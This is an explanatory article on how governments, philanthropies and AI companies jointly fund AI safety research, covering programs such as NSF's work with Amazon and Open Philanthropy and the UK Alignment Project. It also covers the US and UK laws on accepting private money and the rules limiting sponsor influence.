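# Co-funding of AI safety research by governments, philanthropies and companies

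## What co-funding is and which programs have used it

Co-funding of AI safety research means that two or more funders of different kinds pay for the same research program or project. The funders are typically government agencies, charitable foundations and AI companies, in any combination. AI safety research covers fairness and reliability in today's software as well as alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. In an early program, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) joined with Amazon in 2019 to fund work on fairness in AI. Later programs have included philanthropists, the British, Canadian and Australian governments, and several leading AI companies.

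Usually one funder, the host, publishes the call, a public document that invites proposals and states the topics, eligibility and rules (NSF calls it a "solicitation"). The host also receives the proposals and manages merit review, in which outside experts assess them against published criteria. Any other contributor is a sponsor. An interested sponsor is one that can gain or lose from the results, such as a company whose products the researchers study. Some programs have separation rules, which keep a sponsor out of a step such as selection, supervision or publication.

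### Why each would pay

Governments give two reasons for funding safety research, protecting the public and promoting economic growth, and these can conflict. NSF reported that its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI" when it announced the first grants from its 2023 safety program. In the call for the Amazon program, NSF (2019) expected the research to broaden acceptance of AI systems and so help the country profit from them. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, similarly argued in a February 2026 government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that people will not adopt what they do not trust and that alignment research builds trust. A government that pays for safety research is therefore often promoting the technology too, which matters when people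 treat the public agency as the neutral party.

According to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, a government might want to co-fund research with a company because technology companies can apply results quickly if researchers frame their questions around real data and real systems.

Foundations fund AI safety research to fill a gap they think companies and governments leave. Coefficient Giving (2025) makes this case most fully. It argues that a company that makes its AI more capable collects the reward soon and keeps most of it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people, so competing companies spend too little on safety. In its view, governments don't fill the gap because even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit from the research it pays for. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy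 until 18 November 2025, and documents about its program with NSF use the old name. It has made grants for AI safety since 2015, and its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave money for safety research to a federal agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), rather than directly to researchers, probably because of NSF's reach. In 2019, NSF handled about 55,000 proposals and funded about 11,000 of them, at more than 2,000 institutions. Its calls for proposals reach professors who have never thought of asking a philanthropist for money.

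Companies mostly say they co-fund research because the problems are too big for one organisation. When OpenAI joined a British program, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, said the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) is based on a similar claim, that no single lab can make large populations of interacting AI agents safe. Amazon's reason in 2019 was more commercial. Fair and unbiased AI was, in the words of the call, "an important aspect of Amazon's AI initiatives". These statements were all made for public launches, where a company has little reason to list its private gains. Those gains probably include findings it can use in products, early contact with researchers it may want to hire, and credit for having paid.

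### What each can bring

Governments, philanthropies and companies can all contribute cash. Companies can also contribute in kind, by providing computing credits, model access or staff time. For some experiments, these contributions are more useful than a larger grant, because universities can seldom afford industrial-scale computing and may have no other access to a company's most capable models. But credits cannot be used to pay a doctoral student's salary, and the company that provides them usually sets the price used to value them.

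A public agency's particular contribution is its system for merit review and its public standing. A grant that a science agency awards in open competition has credibility that a company's own grant may lack. Some agencies can also lend technical staff. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, helps grant-holders shape their projects and gives them an expert to test ideas with, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Foundations have less extensive systems for merit review, but they may have followed a subject for years before a government takes it up.

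### The life of a grant program

Most grant programs follow the same steps, and a sponsor could influence each one. NSF's procedures are a good example because the agency documents them in detail.

The funders first agree among themselves on a topic, before any applicant hears of the program. A sponsor probably has more influence at this stage than at any later one, and outsiders have the least information about it, because the negotiations are private. A sponsor can steer the program without doing anything improper, by offering money for one subject and not for another.

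The host then writes the call for proposals, and its detailed terms can steer much of the research. In the 2023 call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, its program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, NSF asked for work on systems with machine-learning parts and excluded research on defending such systems against adversaries. Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" would mean for their system from end to end. They could request up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if they planned experiments on an actual system. A sponsor could press for a topic, exclusion, eligibility rule or licensing term, and readers of the call usually cannot tell which partner asked for what.

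An NSF program officer (a scientist, engineer or educator on the agency's staff) reads each proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts, whom the officer picks. The reviewers apply two standing criteria, the potential to advance knowledge and the potential to benefit society, plus any that the particular call adds. A sponsor could suggest reviewers, sit on the panel or only observe. Even observing is useful, because proposals contain many unpublished ideas. NSF excluded Amazon from the review but let Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures observe it.

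The reviewers only advise the program officer, who makes a recommendation to a division director. A grants officer, the only person who can commit the agency's money, then issues the award. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. In a joint program, a sponsor could have a vote or a veto in the award decision. If it pays through its own contract, it could also in principle decline to sign.

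Supervision lasts as long as the grant. NSF requires a progress report every year and delays further payments if the report is missing. A sponsor could also request its own reports, hold calls and site visits, or lend advisers. It is harder to write rules about this kind of influence, because a team that runs its experiments on a sponsor's computers has a reason to stay on good terms with the sponsor even if nobody mentions it.

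Finally, a sponsor could ask to see drafts before publication, to delay a paper while someone files a patent, or to receive a licence to the team's inventions. In the Amazon program, NSF let researchers wait for patent filings but otherwise told them to publish all results promptly. NSF also has its grant-holders write a short public account of the outcome, which it posts unedited.

### The main programs

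NSF and Amazon funded their program in equal shares, each committing up to $10 million over three years, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division in charge, gave the same figures in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Three groups of projects received grants, in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The second group had eleven projects, on subjects including hiring, court proceedings and computer vision (NSF 2021). For the third, NSF announced up to $9.5 million (NSF 2022). NSF and Amazon used parallel awards, in which each funder signs a separate grant or contract with the same project, so the public figures are easy to misread. NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*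 that the award budgets on its website include only its own portion.

In NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF itself, which passed the money on to researchers through its own grants. A public body generally needs gift authority, a legal power to accept and spend donated money, to do this. The partners planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years. The first awards totaled $10.9 million for eleven projects, on topics including power grids, self-driving cars and mathematical guarantees for generative AI.

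The Alignment Project, hosted by the AI Security Institute, is a pooled fund that distributes several funders' contributions through one call for applications. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Private investors offered start-ups venture capital, which, unlike a grant, is given in the hope of a profit. By February 2026, OpenAI had added £5.6 million, Microsoft and others had joined, and the total had passed £27 million, for about 60 projects in eight countries.

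Partners in a pooled program can manage their contributions separately. The Canadian research institute CIFAR put in $1 million, and Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that this money supports four Canadian projects under CIFAR's own program with the Canadian safety institute. The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the AI Security Institute had closed applications and thought a similar program was unlikely that year.

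In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a call for research proposals on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the call. The call covered test environments, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents rely on, and oversight. Applications closed on 8 August.

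Unlike the other programs, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October, is an independent non-profit organisation that will do its own research, with companies as contributors. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share consists of credits and model access, not cash.

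| Program | Year | Partners | Announced sum | Form of contribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence | 2019 | NSF; Amazon | Up to $10 million from each over three years | Cash through parallel awards; optional software, computing and advice from Amazon | ASME; NSF |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | NSF; Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures | $20 million over two fiscal years | Cash through NSF grants, partly from money the philanthropies gave to NSF | NSF |
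| Alignment Project | 2025 | AI Security Institute with other governments' institutes, companies, philanthropies and venture funds | Over £15 million at launch; over £27 million by February 2026 | Cash grants, computing credits, venture capital, expert support | UK government; UK government; AI Security Institute |
| Multi-agent safety call | 2026 | Google DeepMind; Schmidt Sciences; Cooperative AI Foundation; ARIA; Google.org | Up to $10 million | Research funding through one call | Google DeepMind |
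| AI Biosecurity Lab | 2026 | UK government; OpenAI; Anthropic; Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research as research partners | £100 million from government; up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic | Government funding; company credits, model access and technical support | Cabinet Office |

The sums are hard to compare because some are ceilings and others are awards, and they cover different numbers of years. The headline totals also do not show how much of the money would have gone unspent without the partnership. People who argue about such programs disagree more over who should pay and who should choose what gets funded than over the amounts.

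Some people think the public agency alone should choose the projects, even when others help pay for them. Others think that partners who contribute expertise, models and computing as well as money should share in the choice. Still others think companies should not fund research on their own systems at all, even with careful rules about the money.

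## How a government can lawfully accept or match private research money

A US agency that receives a cheque from a foundation or a company usually can't keep it. Under 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), which Congress first enacted in 1849, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable. An official who breaks this rule can lose their job. The money goes into the general fund, not the agency's own budget. Only Congress can then release it, because the Constitution allows withdrawals from the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that sets money aside for a purpose.

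A second rule bars agencies from adding outside money to their appropriations without specific authority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, derives this rule from several laws, including the 1849 one. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) justifies the rule on the grounds that an appropriation limits what a program may spend as well as funding it. If Congress voted $10 million for a program and the agency could raise another $10 million from donors, the agency could run a program twice the size of the one Congress approved, and Congress would lose some of its control over what the government does.

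Officials have applied these rules to sums as small as $60. In 1937 the sponsor of a public works project in Louisiana contributed that amount to it, and GAO's *Authority to Accept Cash Donations or Contributions* (1937) records the finding that no law allowed the government to accept the money for that purpose. A donor can always make a gift to the United States as a whole, but that money goes into the general fund, and the donor has no say over its use. A particular agency can accept and spend a gift only if it has gift authority.

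A government can lawfully combine public and private research money in five main ways. Four are American, and the clearest example of the fifth is in Canada.

| Route | Who signs with whom | Where the private money goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation to the agency | Donor with agency; agency with researchers' institution | To the agency, which regrants it | Open Philanthropy and NSF |
| Parallel awards | Agency and sponsor each sign with the institution | Straight to the institution | Amazon and NSF |
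| Foundation created by statute | Donor with foundation; foundation or agency with researchers | To the foundation, which spends it or passes it to the agency | Foundation for the National Institutes of Health |
| Cooperative research agreement | Partner with federal laboratory | To the laboratory, or into the partner's share of the work | Joint projects at federal laboratories |
| Independent institute | Government and donors with institute; institute with researchers | To the institute | CIFAR |

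### A donation to the agency

Under 42 U.S.C. 1870(f), NSF may receive and use donated funds on the unusual condition that the donor gives them "without restriction", other than that NSF use them to further one or more of its general purposes. In 2007 Congress added an exception for donations to specific prize competitions in basic research.

Accepting private money can require little paperwork. According to GAO, a donor can make a gift just by sending the money with a letter to the head of the agency. The agency generally holds the money in a trust account at the Treasury. In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, the researchers' universities signed an agreement with NSF but not with the philanthropies.

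It is less clear how the donation met the condition. Open Philanthropy described its $5 million as support for that one program and the program's research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. That purpose is much narrower than the general purposes of NSF, which funds most fields of science and engineering.

On a strict reading, a donor who names a program has imposed a restriction. The 2007 amendment supports this reading, since Congress would have had little need for an exception for prize competitions if donors could already earmark their gifts. Congress has also allowed conditions when it wanted to. GAO notes that the State Department's gift statute lets the Secretary accept conditional gifts.

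On a looser reading, Open Philanthropy imposed nothing on NSF, because NSF had its own reasons to run the program, published the call under its own name and planned to spend four times the donated sum. A donor who says what a gift is for may only be describing what the agency already plans to do with it.

The two readings are compatible if the document that transferred the money contained no binding condition. NSF could then lawfully have spent the $5 million on oceanography, and Open Philanthropy would have been relying on NSF's published plans and its interest in keeping a donor's goodwill. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the donation with the statute. A binding promise to spend the money on one program would be much harder to defend under the statute's text.

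By contrast, an agency usually holds a gift on trust and has to respect the donor's terms. GAO gives the example of a woman who left money to a Louisiana state hospital that the federal government had taken over by the time the will took effect. Louisiana worried that the money would disappear into the Treasury, and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, replied in 1941 that the government could spend it only on the hospital. NSF can't accept money with terms like that attached, so its donors don't have this protection. The clause therefore limits a sponsor's influence, because a donor with no enforceable conditions has little legal ground to demand the money back if it dislikes the grants.

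Donated money is still public money, and agencies may spend it only on purposes that the law already allows them to pursue. GAO warns that agencies have sometimes treated gifts as free of the usual rules.

### Parallel awards

Amazon and NSF made parallel awards, so NSF never held Amazon's money. It therefore had nothing to deposit in the Treasury and needed no gift authority. Parallel awards are also the simplest way for an agency to match a private contribution.

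Joint funding by NSF and Amazon made more work for universities. Researchers first submitted one budget for the whole project, without regard to who would pay for what. After choosing the projects, NSF told the winners how the two funders would divide the cost and asked for revised budgets. NSF also sent Amazon the researchers' names, email addresses and institutions, and the amount each institution had requested from NSF, so that Amazon could prepare its own awards, which could be contracts or gifts.

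Researchers had separate obligations under the two agreements. Amazon could ask for reports in its own format and require calls, meetings or site visits, while NSF did not share its own project reports with Amazon. Both agreements had to require researchers to release their source code under a permissive open-source licence and to license any patented inventions to both funders free of charge. But NSF and Amazon each managed their own awards at their own discretion, so NSF's rules applied to Amazon's half of the money only as far as Amazon had agreed to them.

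Direct payment also suits companies that want to contribute computing or staff time. If a company offers these to the agency itself, it must contend with another law, which bars federal officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies or when a statute allows it. In a 2002 letter, GAO confirmed that an agency needs specific statutory authority to accept free goods or services. GAO usually treats gifts of services separately from gifts of money, though it concedes that the difference is small, since a car's owner benefits equally whether someone washes the car or pays for the car wash.

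The legal distinctions can be fine. In 1991, GAO allowed private carriers to install computer equipment at the headquarters of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them, so that people could read the carriers' filed prices electronically. It suggested that the commission's staff could not use the same machines for word processing, because that would give the commission free office equipment. This is less of a concern for NSF than for most agencies, because its statute lets it accept donated property and unpaid help. The question hardly arose in the fairness program, because Amazon offered its software and computing to the researchers rather than to NSF.

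### A foundation created by statute

Congress has also set up private foundations alongside agencies to raise money that the agencies would struggle to raise or spend themselves. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The statute that created the foundation, *Establishment and duties of Foundation*, 42 U.S.C. 290b (2022), makes it a nonprofit corporation that "shall not be an agency or instrumentality of the United States Government". Donations to the foundation are therefore not money received for the government, and the foundation can keep them.

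*Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* (Gallo, Hogue and Sargent, 2022) traces the history of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for Congress. Congress ordered the foundation's creation in 1990, at first to help NIH attract well-known scientists by paying for privately endowed positions. In 1993 Congress widened its purpose to supporting NIH's mission and collaboration with universities, companies and nonprofits. By the time of the report, the foundation had raised more than $1.2 billion.

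NIH also gives the foundation money towards its running costs, so the public pays for some of the staff who raise the private money. The transfer used to be between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, and in March 2022 Congress raised the range to between $1.25 million and $5 million. In return, the foundation gave NIH $22.7 million in assistance in 2019 and $13.3 million in 2020.

The foundation can run a program itself, share the management with NIH or simply raise money for a program that NIH runs. *Foundation for the NIH*, an archived NIH web page, gives an example of each. The foundation managed the Grand Challenges in Global Health initiative, and it shared the management of the Biomarkers Consortium, which looks for measurable signs of disease. For NIH's HEAL program, it raised money and passed it to NIH, which accepted it under its own gift authority. The legal route in this last case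 is the same as for a donation to the agency.

Separation from the government makes foundations of this kind less open. Federal agencies must follow general laws on internal audits, access to records, public meetings and the disclosure of contracts, but these foundations are mostly exempt, as Gallo and colleagues point out. Supporters say the exemption spares them red tape, but critics say it removes the rules that let outsiders check whether a foundation is serving the public or its donors.

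Congress has tried to restore some of that openness. The House Appropriations Committee requires the NIH foundation and its counterpart at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to disclose the source and amount of every gift. They must also publish any restrictions attached to cash gifts and name the donors who imposed them, even those who asked for anonymity. AJMC's *Congress addresses transparency issues raised by the FNIH and CDC Foundation* reports that the committee repeated these requirements after ethical problems at both foundations, including an alcohol study that the industry helped fund.

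### The proposed foundation for NIST

The proposal most relevant to AI safety is a foundation attached to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the foundation could channel philanthropic or company money into the government's own work on AI.

Members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2024, and House Science Committee Democrats argued in *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) that NIST should have the flexibility that other science agencies already get from their foundations. The committee approved an earlier version, according to FedScoop, but it did not become law.

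Supporters tried again in both chambers on 1 April 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), sponsored by Chris Coons and three other senators from both parties, would direct NIST to establish a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement). The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, where it remained in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

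The foundation would have an eleven-member board. It could accept private gifts, make grants and transfer money to NIST, and NIST could contribute between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. Its drafters seem to have learned from complaints about older foundations. According to PolicyRisk, another bill-tracking site, it would have annual audits, a yearly report naming all donors and any restrictions on their gifts, and a review by the Comptroller General within five years.

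Congress has moved faster on NIST's AI work than on private funding for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write NIST's AI center into law. The committee also voted 35 to 0 for a bill that would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models, according to House Science Committee Republicans. Even if written into law, the center would still need gift authority, a foundation or some other lawful arrangement before it could spend a donor's money.

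### Laboratory agreements and independent institutes

A federal laboratory can also work with a company or university under a cooperative research and development agreement (15 U.S.C. 3710a). The partner can contribute money, staff and equipment. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but it can't pay the partner. Such an agreement suits research that government scientists will do alongside a company's engineers, but not a grant program for universities. It also wouldn't help NSF, which has no laboratories of its own.

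Canada's government sends public money out to CIFAR, a registered charity, instead of bringing private money into the government. CIFAR's contribution to the Alignment Project came from the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). CIFAR's supporters include the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec as well as foundations, companies and individuals, so it can combine their contributions without raising the question of whether a ministry may accept a gift.

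Such an institute's independence depends on the terms of its government funding. Davidson describes CIFAR's safety research program as independent and as a core component of the government's safety institute. Both can be true, since a government can set the subject and the budget and leave the institute to run the program. But if the government is unhappy with a project, it must act through its agreement with the institute, because it has no direct contract with the researchers.

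### British rules

Much as in the United States, British government departments normally surrender income to the government's general account, the Consolidated Fund, unless they have permission to keep it. The Treasury can give that permission within limits that Parliament has approved, so departments often don't need a new statute. The Treasury also expects departments to keep a register of the gifts they receive.

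The Alignment Project may not have needed much of this. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the grant contract as one between "the funder(s)" and the institution that employs the lead researcher. That wording would allow a company or foundation to sign the contract and pay the institution directly, much as Amazon did, so the department would never receive the private money. The program can therefore be several legally separate funds even though it looks like one to applicants. Applicants could not negotiate the terms, and the funders normally paid monthly, after the work was done.

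The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits the help that British public bodies may give to "enterprises", meaning organisations that offer goods or services on a market. It applies lighter rules to small sums, called minimal financial assistance, up to £315,000 over three fiscal years. The AI Security Institute told applicants that an enterprise that had already received more than this might be ineligible.

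Whether an organisation counts as an enterprise depends on what it does. A university doing fundamental research without commercial sales is not an enterprise, and the limit generally doesn't apply to universities or charities. A research body that sells AI models might well be one. The Alignment Project offered up to £1 million per project, more than three times the limit, so a start-up could reach the limit with one fairly ordinary grant.

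Private partners can help fund companies, since a foundation's own money is not a public subsidy. The AI Security Institute said only certain funders in the coalition would accept applications from for-profit companies. It didn't say which ones, but the subsidy rules give the government a reason to let other funders make the larger grants to companies.

### Control, speed and transparency

A donation gives the public agency the most control. NSF signs every grant, and all the money follows its rules. With parallel awards, the agency can still choose every project, as NSF did, but the sponsor keeps its own contract with the researchers and any influence that brings. A statutory foundation gives the agency less control. At the NIH foundation, the NIH director sits on the board without a vote, and the voting members fill their own vacancies and may serve any number of terms. Gallo and colleagues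 note that Congress required the board to write bylaws that protect NIH's ability to carry out its public duties, but the same board has to enforce them.

How quickly a government can start co-funding depends mostly on whether the legal authority already exists. An agency with gift authority can accept a donation by letter, and parallel awards need no new law, only a second round of budgets and contracts. Foundations take years to set up. Congress ordered the creation of the NIH foundation in 1990, but it was not incorporated until 1996. Once a foundation is running, it can move quickly, as when NIH chose its foundation to manage a partnership on Covid-19 treatments and vaccines in 2020. For a government that wants to fund AI safety research this year, an existing institute such as CIFAR is probably the quickest choice after parallel awards.

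None of the routes is fully transparent. Congress does not scrutinize donations each year as it does appropriations. GAO complained about this in 1980, when it found that 41 agencies had received $21.6 million in gifts in a single year, and it recommended that agencies disclose more about gifts in their budget requests. A donation that NSF regrants does end up in an ordinary public grant, whose full amount anyone can look up, unlike Amazon's share of the fairness projects. Under the current bill, a NIST foundation would have to publish more about its donors each year than NSF's award pages show about Amazon.

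## The view that the public agency alone should choose: the NSF programs with Amazon and Open Philanthropy

NSF officials have defended taking private money for AI research on the grounds that the agency alone decides who gets it. Henry Kautz of NSF told Nextgov in 2021 that researchers send their proposals to NSF, which puts them through its standard peer review and is the only one to pick the winners. If this view is right, the source of the money matters much less than who chooses the projects, and a company that sells AI can acceptably pay for half of a program on AI fairness.

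People who hold this view don't necessarily object to companies taking part in the research. Kautz thought it natural for NSF and Amazon to combine their resources and expertise. When it announced one group of grants, NSF argued that the most important questions about fair AI need expertise from several sectors, since basic research produces new knowledge and companies turn it into products. On this view, a company's help is welcome once NSF has chosen the projects. The Amazon program's rules likewise limit Amazon strictly before the awards and less strictly afterwards.

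NSF's process gives applicants some protections that a company running its own grants does not have to offer. Reviewers apply published criteria, and NSF sends every applicant an explanation of the decision and the full text of the reviews, without the reviewers' names.

Amazon also benefits from staying out of the selection. In Amazon Science's announcement of the 2022 grants, the company says it takes no part in choosing them, and Prem Natarajan, a vice president in its Alexa division, welcomes "NSF's selection" of thirteen proposals. Amazon could hardly draw on NSF's credibility in this way if it had picked the proposals itself. It could still fund any project it liked through its own grant program, Amazon Research Awards, which the NSF call recommended to researchers as a separate source of money for work on fairness.

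The view depends on trust in NSF's staff as well as in peer review, because the outside reviewers only advise. It also assumes that a sponsor could do the most harm by influencing which proposals are chosen. That is doubtful if the sponsor has already helped decide what the proposals should be about.

### What each sponsor could see before the awards

Amazon could not take part in NSF's review, observe it or receive any information about individual proposals. NSF told the company only how many proposals had arrived, how many organisations had sent them, and how many proposals fell into each rating category. Amazon could tell from these figures whether the program was attracting enough good applications.

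After the selection, NSF told Amazon who had won but nothing about the applicants it rejected. This probably matters to applicants, because a professor who wants to test a large company's products for bias may not want the company to know that she applied and was rejected, especially if she might ask the same company for a grant next year.

Four years later, NSF gave Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures much more access. They could observe the review process and read the proposals, the reviews (without the reviewers' names) and the review panels' summaries. According to the call, they would "only observe", and NSF would make the award decisions.

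The call did not define observing, so it was unclear whether the philanthropies' staff could speak to reviewers or give NSF their opinion of a proposal during a break. Even a silent observer can have some effect, since reviewers and program officers may speak differently when a funder is listening. But observing gives a funder much less influence than a vote, and the published rules gave neither philanthropy a formal way to promote or block a project.

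| Step | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff joining proposals | No rule in the 2019 call; limits in the 2021 call | Not allowed in any role |
| Reading proposals | No | Yes |
| Observing the review | No | Yes |
| Information about the reviews | Summary counts | Unattributed reviews and panel summaries |
| Choosing the projects | NSF alone | NSF alone |
| Agreement with researchers | Separate contract or gift | None; NSF made the grants |
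| Reports | Amazon's own, without confidential information | Information from NSF's annual and final reports |
| Regular meetings | Two a year, one of them in Seattle | One a year |
| Software licence | Permissive licence required, copyleft banned | No special condition in the call |
| Licence to inventions | Free licence for Amazon and NSF | No special condition in the call |

### Why the philanthropies had more access than the company

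NSF doesn't explain the difference in its calls, but the most likely reason is commercial. Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and Amazon employs many people who could use them. By reading proposals for making AI fairer, Amazon would also have learned what its competitors' academic partners were working on and which professors and students it might want to hire. Researchers might reasonably have responded by leaving out their best ideas or not applying. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures make grants and don't sell AI systems, so applicants had less to fear from them.

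The legal form of the money probably mattered as well. Amazon had its own agreement with every winning team and could ask the team directly about its work, but the philanthropies had no such agreements. If they had also stayed out of the review and received no reports, they would have learned little more than the public about how their donation was used. Information was one of the few things NSF could offer a donor without also offering control.

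A less comfortable explanation is that Open Philanthropy wanted to see the proposals to learn about the field and had the leverage to ask. A foundation that makes its own AI safety grants could use them to find professors it has never met, and could approach professors whose good proposals NSF had no money for. That might be excellent for those professors and for the research, but an applicant who knows that a large private funder will see her proposal may write it partly for that funder, even though the funder has no vote.

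Open Philanthropy had no product to sell, but it could still care a great deal about which proposals won. It recommended its grant to NSF under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, and it had its own opinions about which risks were serious. The case for trusting a foundation with proposals is that it has less reason than a company to exploit them. Published limits on what the philanthropies could do with the proposals would have strengthened that case. The call contained none, though NSF may have agreed to some privately.

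NSF took one precaution that fits this reading by barring employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Without that ban, a foundation employee could have helped write one proposal and then read the reviews of competing proposals. A letter of support would have been nearly as bad, since it would have shown reviewers which project the funder wanted.

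Amazon faced no such ban in 2019. Only universities and non-profit organisations could apply, so Amazon could not submit a proposal. But NSF placed no restriction on who could lead a project and said nothing about applicants with ties to the company. This mattered less than it would have in the later program, because nobody at Amazon could see the competing proposals. An Amazon scientist could still appear on an application for money that came partly from Amazon, and reviewers might have taken the scientist's name as a sign of the company's approval.

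### What the sponsors could do after the awards

Once NSF had chosen the projects, Amazon's researchers could advise a team if the team asked, or if NSF suggested it and the team agreed. They could also host students as interns. Kautz counted this as an advantage of the program, telling Nextgov that students would learn about the problems companies face and might hear of jobs at Amazon.

The 2019 call limited this contact in several ways. Under its terms, Amazon's staff were there to benefit the researchers and would not try to direct the work. Researchers could ignore their advice, and no team had to use Amazon's software or computing. These rules are sensible protections against Amazon giving orders, but they can't remove its influence. A team leader who hopes to place her students at Amazon, or to apply later for an Amazon Research Award, still has a reason to listen to its scientists.

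Amazon could require reports from researchers, but NSF would instruct them not to share anything confidential or non-public in these reports or in discussions with the company. NSF could also join any call or meeting that Amazon required. If everyone followed these rules, the reports would have contained little that a competitor couldn't have found in the team's papers.

The rule on informal advice was looser. Researchers were not to tell Amazon anything they didn't intend to share widely. Scientists normally intend to publish their results, so on a natural reading, a researcher could discuss an unfinished experiment with an Amazon adviser months before anyone else heard about it.

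NSF also required each team to send someone to two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, and to budget for the travel. Other researchers, officials and people from industry would attend too, but the meetings gave Amazon's scientists an easy way to meet every team in the program, including those that never asked for an adviser.

The philanthropies had less contact with the researchers than Amazon did. Teams in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program met once a year. The call did not provide for advisers or internships, but NSF shared information from the teams' annual and final reports with both philanthropies. Unlike the earlier calls, which had limited Amazon to public information, this one set no such limit on the philanthropies.

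NSF managed the two kinds of sponsor in nearly opposite ways. The philanthropies could read a project's documents from the proposal to the final report, but had no formal role in the work. Amazon knew nothing about a project until NSF had chosen it, but could then visit the laboratory. Which arrangement poses the greater risk depends on when sponsors influence research. NSF was right to worry most about Amazon during the review if that influence occurs when reviewers compare proposals, but if it occurs over three years of conversations about methods and results, the rules were weakest during the period when Amazon had the most contact with researchers.

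### Software and patents

The Amazon program's most detailed conditions concerned intellectual property. The program required permissive licences for source code, such as the BSD and Apache licences, which let anyone use and change the code and build it into a commercial product. NSF banned copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. The ban included the Mozilla Public License and every version of the GNU General Public License.

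A company that wants to put research code into its products has reason to prefer permissive licences. If a university had released a tool for detecting bias under the General Public License, Amazon couldn't have distributed software containing the tool without also releasing that software's source code. The ban avoided this problem. It also helped Amazon's competitors, small companies and public bodies, since a permissive licence gives everybody the same rights. Researchers who wanted to ensure that improvements to their code stayed public lost out.

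Teams contributing to an established copyleft project could ask for an exception, but NSF and Amazon both had to agree. Teams also needed an arrangement with both funders before they could include other people's code that would limit open-source release. These clauses gave Amazon a veto over some small practical decisions in projects it had played no part in choosing, and they are the rules' clearest example of Amazon having a formal say over how the researchers worked.

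Amazon had a more valuable advantage with inventions. If researchers patented anything that came out of the joint award, they had to give both funders a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to it. The university could still sell rights to others, and Amazon could sub-license its own rights. If a team had patented a better way to check hiring software for discrimination, for example, Amazon could have used it without paying, while a competitor would have had to negotiate with the university.

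This looks more like a problem for fair competition than for honest research. A free licence makes a sponsor want useful inventions, but gives it no particular reason to suppress bad news about its products. The licence does make it hard to describe Amazon's contribution as a gift to the public, because in return for its share of the cost Amazon got the right to use whatever the teams invented without further payment. The philanthropies asked for nothing similar in the published call, where the only special condition on the awards was the annual meeting.

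### What changed in the 2021 call

By the last round of the Amazon program, NSF had added a restriction on applicants with ties to Amazon, while the rules on review, reporting, software and patents were essentially the same as in 2019. Anyone who worked for, consulted for or had a service agreement with the company could join a proposal only if their main job was at another organisation and they took part strictly in that capacity. For example, a professor who consulted for Amazon one day a week could apply as a professor.

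This rule is still weaker than the ban NSF later imposed on the philanthropies' employees. Many computer science academics also work with large technology companies, so a complete ban might have excluded some of the best applicants. But a professor who consults for Amazon is still its consultant when she writes a proposal, and the rule dealt with her formal role rather than her income from the sponsor.

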